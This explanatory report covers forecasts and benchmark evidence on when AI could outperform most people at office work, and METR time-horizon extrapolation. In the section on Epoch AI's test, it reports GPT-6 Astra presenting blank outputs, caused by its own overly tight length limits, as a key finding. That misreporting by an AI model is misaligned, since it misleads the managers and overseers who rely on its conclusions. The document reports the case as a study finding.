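# When AI may outperform most people at office work, and whether physical tasks will delay recognition of AGI

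## What would it mean for AI to outperform most people at office work?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do things for which people use intelligence. Its best-known products today are large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can write, calculate, program and operate other software. Companies increasingly sell these models as agents, which work through long, multi-step assignments with little supervision. Much of what agents do is office work, and forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will do that work better than most people. Some people expect that even then, the public will deny that a machine is generally intelligent for as long as it cannot also do physical tasks such as stacking a shelf or fixing a tap.

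Office work, also called white-collar or knowledge work, is paid work done mainly with information, most of it at a computer. Bookkeepers, lawyers and programmers do mostly office work, while nurses and electricians do some alongside their other tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be, which people set the standard and whether physical tasks count. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. The disagreement about physical tasks concerns embodiment, which means having a body, such as a robot, through which a system senses and acts on the physical world. A language model without a body can write good instructions for changing a tyre but cannot change one itself.

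### How much work is office work?

A convenient measure of office work is the share of jobs that people can do from home, since a system without a body might also be able to do them. In the best-known estimate, *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) found that 37 percent of jobs in the United States, accounting for 46 percent of wages, can be done from home. They used surveys of working conditions to exclude every occupation with an obvious obstacle to remote work, such as daily outdoor work or very little use of email. The share is lower in poorer countries.

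The 37 percent figure is less certain than it looks. Dingel and Neiman say they looked for characteristics that clearly rule out working from home and neglected many others, and according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, they regard their figure as an upper bound. The estimate also depends heavily on the cut-off points. In *How many jobs can be done remotely?*, Wiebe (2025) moved them half a point in each direction on the surveys' five-point scale and got estimates of 25 percent and 59 percent.

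Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, counted tasks instead of jobs. Its researcher had a language model label every task in the US government's occupational database as remote or not. The model labeled about 34 percent of tasks as remote, but only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group. The researcher suspects that the pandemic explains part of the gap with Dingel and Neiman's estimate, because people in 2020 accepted doing things by video that they would normally have wanted to do in person. Fewer people actually work from home than either estimate suggests could. The Minneapolis Fed reports that nearly 22 percent of US workers did at least some work from home in 2025.

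A third is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of the share of American work tasks that a person can do through a screen. Many of those tasks belong to jobs that also include work that can't be done that way.

### Tasks and jobs

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as reconciling a bank account. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer has given to one person, who is responsible for all of them. People who make forecasts about AI often go wrong by measuring its performance on tasks and then making claims about jobs.

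AI could do most of the work in a job without being able to do the whole job. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) uses an existing rating of how much of each task generative AI could do and adds up the results by occupation. Office and administrative support came out highest, with 75.5 percent of tasks exposed to automation, compared with 47.5 percent for legal occupations and 8.9 percent for construction. AI could perform only about 1 percent of jobs entirely without significant oversight, but it could do between 90 and 99 percent of the work in jobs that make up more than a quarter of US employment.

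The underlying rating dates from 2024 and was a judgement of potential rather than a test, so the levels are probably too low by now. The lopsided shape is more useful, because it makes it consistent to believe both that AI can do 95 percent of the work in a great many offices and that it can replace almost nobody outright. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues that the remaining tasks can become the bottleneck that determines the quality of the whole service, and so become more valuable as the rest gets cheaper.

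Counting tasks also ignores that some take five minutes a week and others fill the day. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates the hours by multiplying how often workers do each task by how long it takes each time. Among actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, 37 percent of tasks are highly exposed to AI, but those tasks fill 89 percent of working time. Massage therapists spend only 16 percent of their time on the 44 percent of their tasks that are highly exposed, because those tasks are record-keeping and treatment plans. The durations rest on a language model's ranking of which tasks take longer, which the researchers checked against small groups of workers in five occupations. The shares are therefore rough, but an error of a few points would not change the contrast between actuaries and massage therapists.

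### What "outperform most people" leaves open

Whether AI outperforms most people at office work depends on which people it is compared with. A typical adult cannot prepare a set of company accounts, so a system could beat most adults at accounting and still be worse than every working accountant. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes one common standard as performance at the level of a typical human across most professions. Another standard is matching the best human professionals. An employer would compare the system with a typical working professional, which is a standard between those two.

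The range of tasks is just as loosely defined, and the choice between "most", "nearly all" and "all" makes a large difference. In Arnon's figures, jobs where AI could do nearly all the tasks make up more than a quarter of employment, while jobs where it could do all of them make up about 1%.

Reliability tends to get less attention than it deserves. If a system gets each task right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a mistake is *p*ⁿ. At 95 percent per task, it completes twenty tasks without a mistake about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it does so about 82 percent of the time. This calculation is too simple because real mistakes cluster on the hard tasks, but it explains why a system that is right nearly every time can still need supervision.

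The remaining choice is whether to count cost, which includes checking and redoing the system's work as well as running it. Suppose a run costs $30, a person's check costs $40, and one result in four needs redoing for $100. Each finished task then costs $95 on average. The system would be more expensive than a person who charges $80, though it might still outperform that person on skill.

### An accountant's month

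O*NET OnLine, the public site of the government database mentioned above, lists thirty tasks for accountants and auditors. A month at a medium-sized company might draw on these:

| Part of the month | Tasks | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Most days | Process invoices, assign entries to the right accounts | Records and software |
| The month-end close | Reconcile accounts, prepare adjusting entries, compare costs with the budget | Records, software and a sense of which document governs |
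| Checks on site | Inspect cash on hand, examine inventory | Someone in the building |
| Dealings with people | Interview workers, confer with company officials, represent the client before the tax authority | Trust and standing, often face to face |

AI ought to be strongest in the top two rows. Language models passed accounting's professional exams years ago. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 85.1 percent for a 2023 model across four certifications. The paper then tests newer models on 160 accounting tasks from the books of ten invented companies, with each company's books frozen at a month-end. Accountants wrote the tasks and, for each one, a list of points that a correct answer must contain. The best model of July 2026, which its maker has since replaced, met 56.4 percent of the points.

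Each model also attempted every task eight times. The best model by this measure got 21.5 percent of tasks completely right at least once, but no model got more than 2.6 percent completely right all eight times. Both numbers are low partly because Benchek and colleagues deliberately chose companies on which earlier models had scored badly. That choice less easily explains the gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably.

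The models' ranking at bookkeeping also depended on the budget. With a limit of $50 per task, an average run cost $32.36 for the top model and $5.25 for a competing model, and their scores were less than four points apart. With a limit of $1, the top model's score fell from 55.2 percent to 11.8 percent, while the competing model still scored 47.2 percent.

The mistakes were subtle. One model released $15,000 of restricted donations because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. Another, working on a different company, matched the ledger to the accounts and confirmed the supporting balances, but missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees recorded in the wrong account, which was the error the task was built around. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, misread instructions and lapses of professional judgement similarly lay behind 85 percent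 of the strongest agents' faulty attempts. An experienced reviewer might catch such errors, but only by redoing much of the work.

Suppose a much better system beat nine in ten accountants at everything in the top two rows, every time and for a few dollars. By any ordinary reading, it would outperform most people at most of the job. It still couldn't count the stock or meet the tax inspector in person, and the company would want a person to answer for any errors in the figures. The company would therefore keep an accountant, who would have much more time for other work.

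A mild version of this has already happened. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes a study in which accountants who used AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner than those who did not, and spent 8.5 percent less time on routine processing. Audit, tax strategy and valuation remained largely untouched. The users and non-users may differ in other ways, and the tools are now old.

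AI could still replace the accountant, because an employer can divide the job's tasks differently. If a warehouse clerk counts the stock and an outside adviser deals with the tax authority, AI may be able to do all the remaining work.

### Capability, deployment and recognition

The accountant's case mixes three things that happen at different times. *Capability* is what a system can do when it has the task, the tools and the information. Researchers measure it by giving the system real work and comparing the results with those of professionals. *Deployment* is the use of a capability in firms and other organisations. Researchers can track it through business records and surveys of workers. *Recognition* is acceptance by most of the public, or by most experts, that a system is AGI. Researchers can measure it with opinion polls.

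AI's capability, its use at work, and its recognition as AGI can diverge widely. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports from a national survey that 45 percent of US workers used AI for their jobs in May 2026. Yet fewer than 3 percent of individual work tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. A capability test would not have predicted that AI use would be spread so thinly across tasks, and neither figure measures whether anyone thinks AGI has arrived.

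Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between capability, deployment and large effects on society. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads 100 percent of probability over the coming years, usually with some left over for "never", instead of naming a single date. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a milestone a 5 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, 25 percent by the end of 2029, 50 percent by the end of 2033 and 75 percent by the end of 2045. The remaining 25 percent is for later dates or never. The median forecast is 2033, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The middle half of the probability runs from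 2029 to 2045. Published ranges are usually intervals of this sort, though some cover 80 or 90 percent of the probability.

The median can differ from the most likely year. In this example, the most likely years are 2028 and 2029, at about 10 percent each, and after 2033 the chance drops to roughly 2 percent a year and stays there for a long time. AI forecasts are often lopsided like this, so a headline that gives only "2033" leaves out both the earlier and the later possibilities. For a reader who needs to prepare, the one-in-four chance by 2029 matters at least as much as the median.

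A survey's median forecast combines many people's answers, but it can also depend heavily on how the question is worded, so readers need to know the exact question to interpret the date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later.

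A median also does not show how much the respondents disagree. In 2025 a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. A solution by that date would support the higher estimate but would not refute the lower one, since events with a 30 percent chance happen about three times in ten. Judging a forecaster takes many resolved questions, and none about AGI itself have been resolved yet.

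## How well does AI do office work now?

In November 2026, the best AI model completed 41.3 percent of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who had done them. Thirteen months earlier, the best result was 2.5 percent. AI models score much higher on other tests, sometimes for work that no employer would accept without changes. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing what work the test contains and what counts as a pass.

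### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing to a test of paid office work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI developers, built it from 240 projects that professionals had already finished. They hired 358 experienced freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They added a few projects from elsewhere and removed those that were incomplete or hard for evaluators to judge.

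Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. Together they took over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to hand in finished work. Three people independently compare it with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority judges the AI's work acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy a checklist and still look unprofessional, particularly in design.

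| When | Best agent or model | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Manus is an agent from Butterfly Effect, and the Claude models come from Anthropic. Sources differ on the July figure: the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent, while the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gives 16.1 percent. US export controls had interrupted the test of Fable 5 when evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects, and the model passed 16.1 percent of those. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would give 14.6 percent. The 15.8 percent figure corresponds to 38 passes out of 240, so the evaluators probably finished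 the remaining projects later.

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9 percent, so more than half of the gain since October 2025 came with a single new version. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 21.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent, a difference of one project. With 240 projects, luck could move a score like 41.3 percent by about six points in either direction, which is much less than Fable 5.2's lead.

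Better models explain only part of the rise in scores. In 2025 each agent could spend at most $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose maker charged more for the same amount of text. The agents also got up to 24 hours, a computer with more than thirty professional programs, and a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this review improved the results. An employer could arrange the same thing, so the higher scores are a fair measure of what AI can do, though a less accurate measure of how fast the models themselves improved.

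Pass-or-fail grading also makes progress look sudden. Suppose a client rejects any project that misses one of ten requirements, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each. A 2.5 percent pass rate then corresponds to a 69 percent chance per requirement, 15.8 percent to 83 percent, and 41.3 percent to 92 percent. Real projects are messier, but the agents may well have improved more steadily than the automation rate did. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that newer models beat older ones in direct comparisons, even though nearly all of them failed nearly every project.

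Two features of the judging make the 41.3 percent score hard to interpret, and they have opposite effects. The standard is the finished work of a professional whom the researchers had selected for experience, so a second competent freelancer probably would not score 100 percent either. This makes the AI look further from ordinary human performance than it is. But evaluators had at most 20 minutes for each piece of work and took 11.4 minutes on average, which was enough to notice an empty file but may not be enough to find a wrong dimension in a floor plan that otherwise looks good. We can therefore be less certain of the passes recorded in 2026 than of the failures recorded in 2025.

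The evaluators' 94.4 percent agreement in 2025 is little reassurance, because almost everything failed that year. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5 percent of the work would have agreed about 95 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

### What passes and what fails

A client would notice many of the 2025 failures at once. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the work, missing parts in 35.7 percent, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 percent and inconsistencies in 14.8 percent. Some work had more than one of these problems. One typical failure was a video that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Another was a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

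The successes were mostly in sound, images, writing and simple code. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined a voice-over to its opening and closing music. They also produced acceptable logos, reports and interactive charts. These were mostly small jobs. Manus passed 2.5 percent of the projects, but those were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2 percent of the value of the whole set.

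By July 2026 the work looked much better, and its faults were harder to see. One client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise cut, a pointed oval. The project required a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs that hold the stone had a crude rounded shape that a professional would have corrected.

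Another client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom. The picture should have been rendered from a 3D model, but the model was a misshapen block without surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture could easily have paid for the work.

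In a third project, the agent had to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company from a recorded voice-over, the only file provided. Fable 5's animation was smoother than earlier models' and followed the sound more closely. But the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not have accepted any of Fable 5's three results as finished work.

People still do the judging because AI judges are bad at catching fakes like the bathroom picture. The centre built an automatic judge, an AI agent that opens both versions and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers tuned it on older models until its verdicts matched those of people, who had passed 3.3 percent of the work. On newer models it passed far too much. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.25 percent and 8.33 percent.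 To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around inside it, which AI judges struggled to do for the same reason AI workers did. The automatic judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so scores from AI judges are more useful for comparing models with one another than for comparing them with people.

### GDPval

AI looks much better on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. Experienced professionals write tasks based on their jobs, such as making a spreadsheet or presentation. Other professionals then compare the model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

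OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 percent of its comparisons with experts in December 2025. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50 percent. If judges call a share *t* of the comparisons ties, that model would score (1 + *t*)/2, or 60 percent when a fifth are ties. GPT-5.2 therefore did better than the experts unless ties made up more than about 42 percent of its comparisons.

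GDPval uses human experts to grade the work because its automatic grader is less reliable. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI found that the grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. That gap is much smaller than the errors of the automatic judge on freelance projects, perhaps because a grader can read a memo or spreadsheet more easily than it can inspect a 3D model.

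OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra when it launched the model in September 2026, as TechRepublic pointed out in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Companies often drop a test once their models score so high that new versions hardly differ, which may be why OpenAI left it out. The strongest evidence that AI performs at a professional's level therefore still comes from older models.

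### Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld and AutomationBench

The companies regularly report scores on three other tests in their announcements. These tests compare AI with people less directly than the Remote Labor Index and GDPval do, but the companies update their scores more often.

Agents' Last Exam tests whether agents can reliably do economically valuable work in 55 areas of non-physical professional work. Dawn Song's team at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it, according to Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 59.3 percent for the model of the same name, 55.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 48.7 percent for Fable 5. The title of Machine Heart's article indicates that Fable 5 had passed none of the hardest tasks, so a model can evidently have a respectable average on this test and still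 fail all of the most difficult work.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company says it scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the same exam, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and costs substantially less to run. But Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as the previous Astra on the Remote Labor Index, so the best model for one kind of office work may not be the best for another.

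OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate an ordinary desktop computer. The software company MindStudio describes the tasks as opening applications, finding files, filling out forms and completing multi-step office-style jobs without help. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and roughly 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores cover only the tasks that need no internet connection, and they include credit for partly finished tasks.

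Models score higher on a newer edition, OSWorld 2.1. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3 percent on it in November, again on offline tasks with partial credit. But part of the apparent progress comes from the change of edition, since GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5 percent on 2.1, about seven points more than on 2.0. Even so, errors in routine work on a screen are becoming uncommon.

AutomationBench covers business workflows, which are series of routine steps such as taking an order from an email through to an invoice. Scores here are lower but have risen very quickly. Within 2026, Fable 5 scored 17.4 percent, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did slightly better, earning 53.9 percent of the available score, the highest in the results that Anthropic published in November.

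### An employer tries AI on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group that estimated how many tasks people can do remotely, tested AI models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. The models had to find the relevant background themselves and use the necessary tools.

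Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues say that if an employee had submitted any of these results, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. The models tended to meet the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

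GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that was more serious than missing a requirement. In a small experiment on other AI models, it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled a manager who read only the conclusion.

Fable 5.1 did badly when asked to make a graph in Epoch's house style, a task that depended on taste. Despite having many examples, it put far too much information on the graph, while Epoch's designer had made a clean, simple one. In general, the models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples.

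The one clear success was making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. For everything else, someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. In November the group repeated the exercise with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees.

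Epoch is a small research organisation whose work is more demanding than that of many offices, so a company that mostly processes forms could probably hand more tasks to AI. The exercise is valuable because the people who graded the work would have had to use it.

### Why the tests disagree

GPT-5.2 won or tied about seven in ten comparisons with experts on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, the same model completed one project in forty, according to Scale Labs. GPT-6 Astra, which is several versions newer, also gets very different scores on different tests:

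| Test | Kind of work and grading | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, pass or fail | 20.8% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work in 55 areas | 59.3% |
| Epoch AI's tasks | One employer's work, credit for each requirement | 65% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Desktop tasks, credit for partial completion | 72.6% |

Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take people more than twice as long as the tasks in earlier comparable tests, but length alone doesn't explain how models perform on them. Models pass the long projects at least as often as the short ones, so METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, fits this test poorly. According to the Center for AI Safety, the models of July 2026 still could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they took only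 a few minutes to finish digital art or programming that would take a person hours. Length matters mainly because more can go wrong in a longer project.

The kind of file makes a bigger difference. GDPval tasks typically produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a language model can make largely by writing text or code. Many freelance projects instead produce a video, a sound recording, a 3D model or an architect's drawing. A person can watch a video and notice that the voice and picture are out of sync. Many of the agents' failures in 2025 happened because they couldn't check their work in this way and correct it.

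Models have since become much better at interpreting images. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right button or field in a screenshot, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7 percent. But GPT-6 Astra failed about four in five freelance projects. Finding the button that exports a drawing is evidently much easier than recognizing that the drawing is ugly or that a builder could not use it.

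Missing context also explains part of the gap, though less than one might expect on the Remote Labor Index, because the professionals supplied the briefs and files for their own projects and an agent therefore has the information it needs. In ordinary office work, the most useful information is often in an old email or a colleague's head. Epoch's tasks are more realistic in this respect because the models had to work out the house style from past examples, which they did particularly badly.

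How a test treats a single flaw probably matters most. A tax return with nine of ten figures right is not 90 percent usable. OSWorld's partial scores and Epoch's checklists would give credit for the nine correct figures, while the Remote Labor Index would give credit only if a client would accept the whole return. The accounting test described earlier had the same gap between points earned and tasks completed.

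Checklists can also miss what a client cares about. AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work for which Anthropic lists results, scores models both on a checklist and by Elo, a chess rating system based on direct comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon have almost identical checklist scores, at 61.2 and 61.8 percent. But Opus 5.5's Elo rating is 189 points higher, which on the usual Elo scale means its work would win about three comparisons in four. Its work is preferred for something the checklist barely measures, perhaps clarity or polish.

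The Remote Labor Index has a more realistic standard for a typical office, but GDPval has a more realistic mix of work, since many office workers make spreadsheets and few make 3D rings or animated advertisements. AI can therefore probably complete more than 41 percent of ordinary office assignments without any correction when the assignment is self-contained and the result is text or numbers. The share is probably still well below what GDPval's scores suggest, because a result can win a comparison with an expert's and still contain an error that someone has to fix before using it.

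### What the tests leave out

A fair test has to give every model the same material, and someone has to be able to grade the result soon afterwards. Much office work does not meet those conditions. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. It also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, 43 met the researchers' conditions and 23 are in the final set. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model could pass every project and still be worse than people at the excluded kinds of work.

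Tests have recently begun to include simulated colleagues. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes ORGWorld, which tests models on a nine-hour working day in each of 56 fictional companies. Each company has nine computer systems, a handbook of 29 documents and 15 simulated colleagues. New requests arrive during the day while the model works on a project that involves several departments. The model passes the day only if it does everything required and nothing the rules prohibit.

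Fable 5.2 passed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4 percent. Thirteen of the 18 models passed fewer than 20 percent. The best models can already juggle several duties and follow company rules, at least with programmed colleagues. This weakens the common argument that AI can only do isolated tasks. But working with programmed colleagues is still very different from a real meeting, where people leave things unsaid, change their minds and remember who let them down.

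Negotiation is even harder to test. A good negotiator has to judge what the other side would accept, which the other side has reasons to hide. The quality of the deal may become clear only years later, when a supplier goes bankrupt or a client comes back. A model can practise on simulated opponents, but nobody can grade it against the result of the same real negotiation, because that negotiation happens only once.

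None of these tests covers knowledge built up over months on the job either. A freelance project may take a person a hundred hours, but the brief and files already contain what the agent needs. An employee who has spent two years at a company knows which customer always pays late, which report the director actually reads and why the last attempt to change the software failed. Most of this isn't written down. New employees don't know it either, so an AI can be excused for lacking it in its first week, but not in its second year. No test yet measures how well a model would learn on the job over that time.

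Responsibility is missing for a different reason. A test can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but the model faces no consequences for them. Even if the model scores higher, a person still has to answer for its errors, as in the accountant's case.

The business professor Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the newest models almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He adds that this standard leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve. A manager who has to prepare a budget and persuade two departments to accept it could now give AI much of the work on the budget. The persuading is much harder to hand over, and no test has measured how well AI would do it.

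## How do forecasters turn trends into a date?

Most dated forecasts about AI start with a measurement that has been rising for some time. The forecaster fits a curve to past results, extends it, and finds when it crosses a level chosen to represent the event. Choosing the measurement and the level is much harder than doing the arithmetic, and a modest change to either choice can move the date by years.

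Earlier forecasters had little to measure except computers, so they estimated how much computing power the human brain uses and predicted AGI for the year when machines would have as much. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Forecasters can now use tests in which AI does long tasks.

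### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it because it was unclear what ordinary test scores meant in practice.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the first step, which is to measure how long each task takes a person. METR hires professionals who average about five years' experience, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

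A model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's chance of success, which is high for very short tasks and falls towards zero as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is also an average across tasks with very different results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in which third could get much better results from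 the model than a 50% success rate.

In November 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If the doubling time stays the same, the wait for any longer horizon is

months = 3.6 × log₂(target ÷ 27).

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long as 27 hours. Models would need 2.6 doublings to reach it, which would take about nine months, until around September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long as 27 hours. Models would need 6.2 doublings to reach that, which would take about 22 months, until the autumn of 2028.

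Those dates are for when AI succeeds half the time, a rate few employers would accept. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so a stricter standard delays the date by a fixed amount. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it lags by 2.3 doublings, or about eight months.

| Assumption | Wait for a working month | Wait for a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 9 months | 22 months |
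| 80% success, with a horizon a fifth as long | 18 months | 31 months |
| 50% success, doubling every 7 months | 18 months | 43 months |

The last row is there because the doubling time matters more than the starting point. METR's figures for individual models are quite uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But at 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size moves the date by only about four months. The reanalysis also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however the human times were treated.

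Forecasters disagree more about how far back the trend should go. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. A forecaster who uses that longer record, with a doubling time of about seven months, would expect horizons to reach a working year in mid-2030, almost two years later than the recent pace implies. The recent pace is probably the better guide. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, including METR's, and that it was two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All the leading models are now reasoning models.

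Cotra's own forecast shows how easily a noisy measurement can mislead. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March this seemed much too low, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, since METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. METR later added harder tasks, and the November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original prediction.

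Statistical evidence also suggests that some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the case for drawing one line through all the data since 2019. It affects the recent trend less, because the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago and horizons have kept doubling quickly.

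Forecasts for office work depend most on the assumption that progress on METR's tasks is a guide to progress on other tasks. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with answers a computer can check. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because its human times are closer to those of a new hire or outside contractor than of an employee who knows the project. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Office work with a horizon a hundred times shorter than that of METR's tasks would be 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at the current pace.

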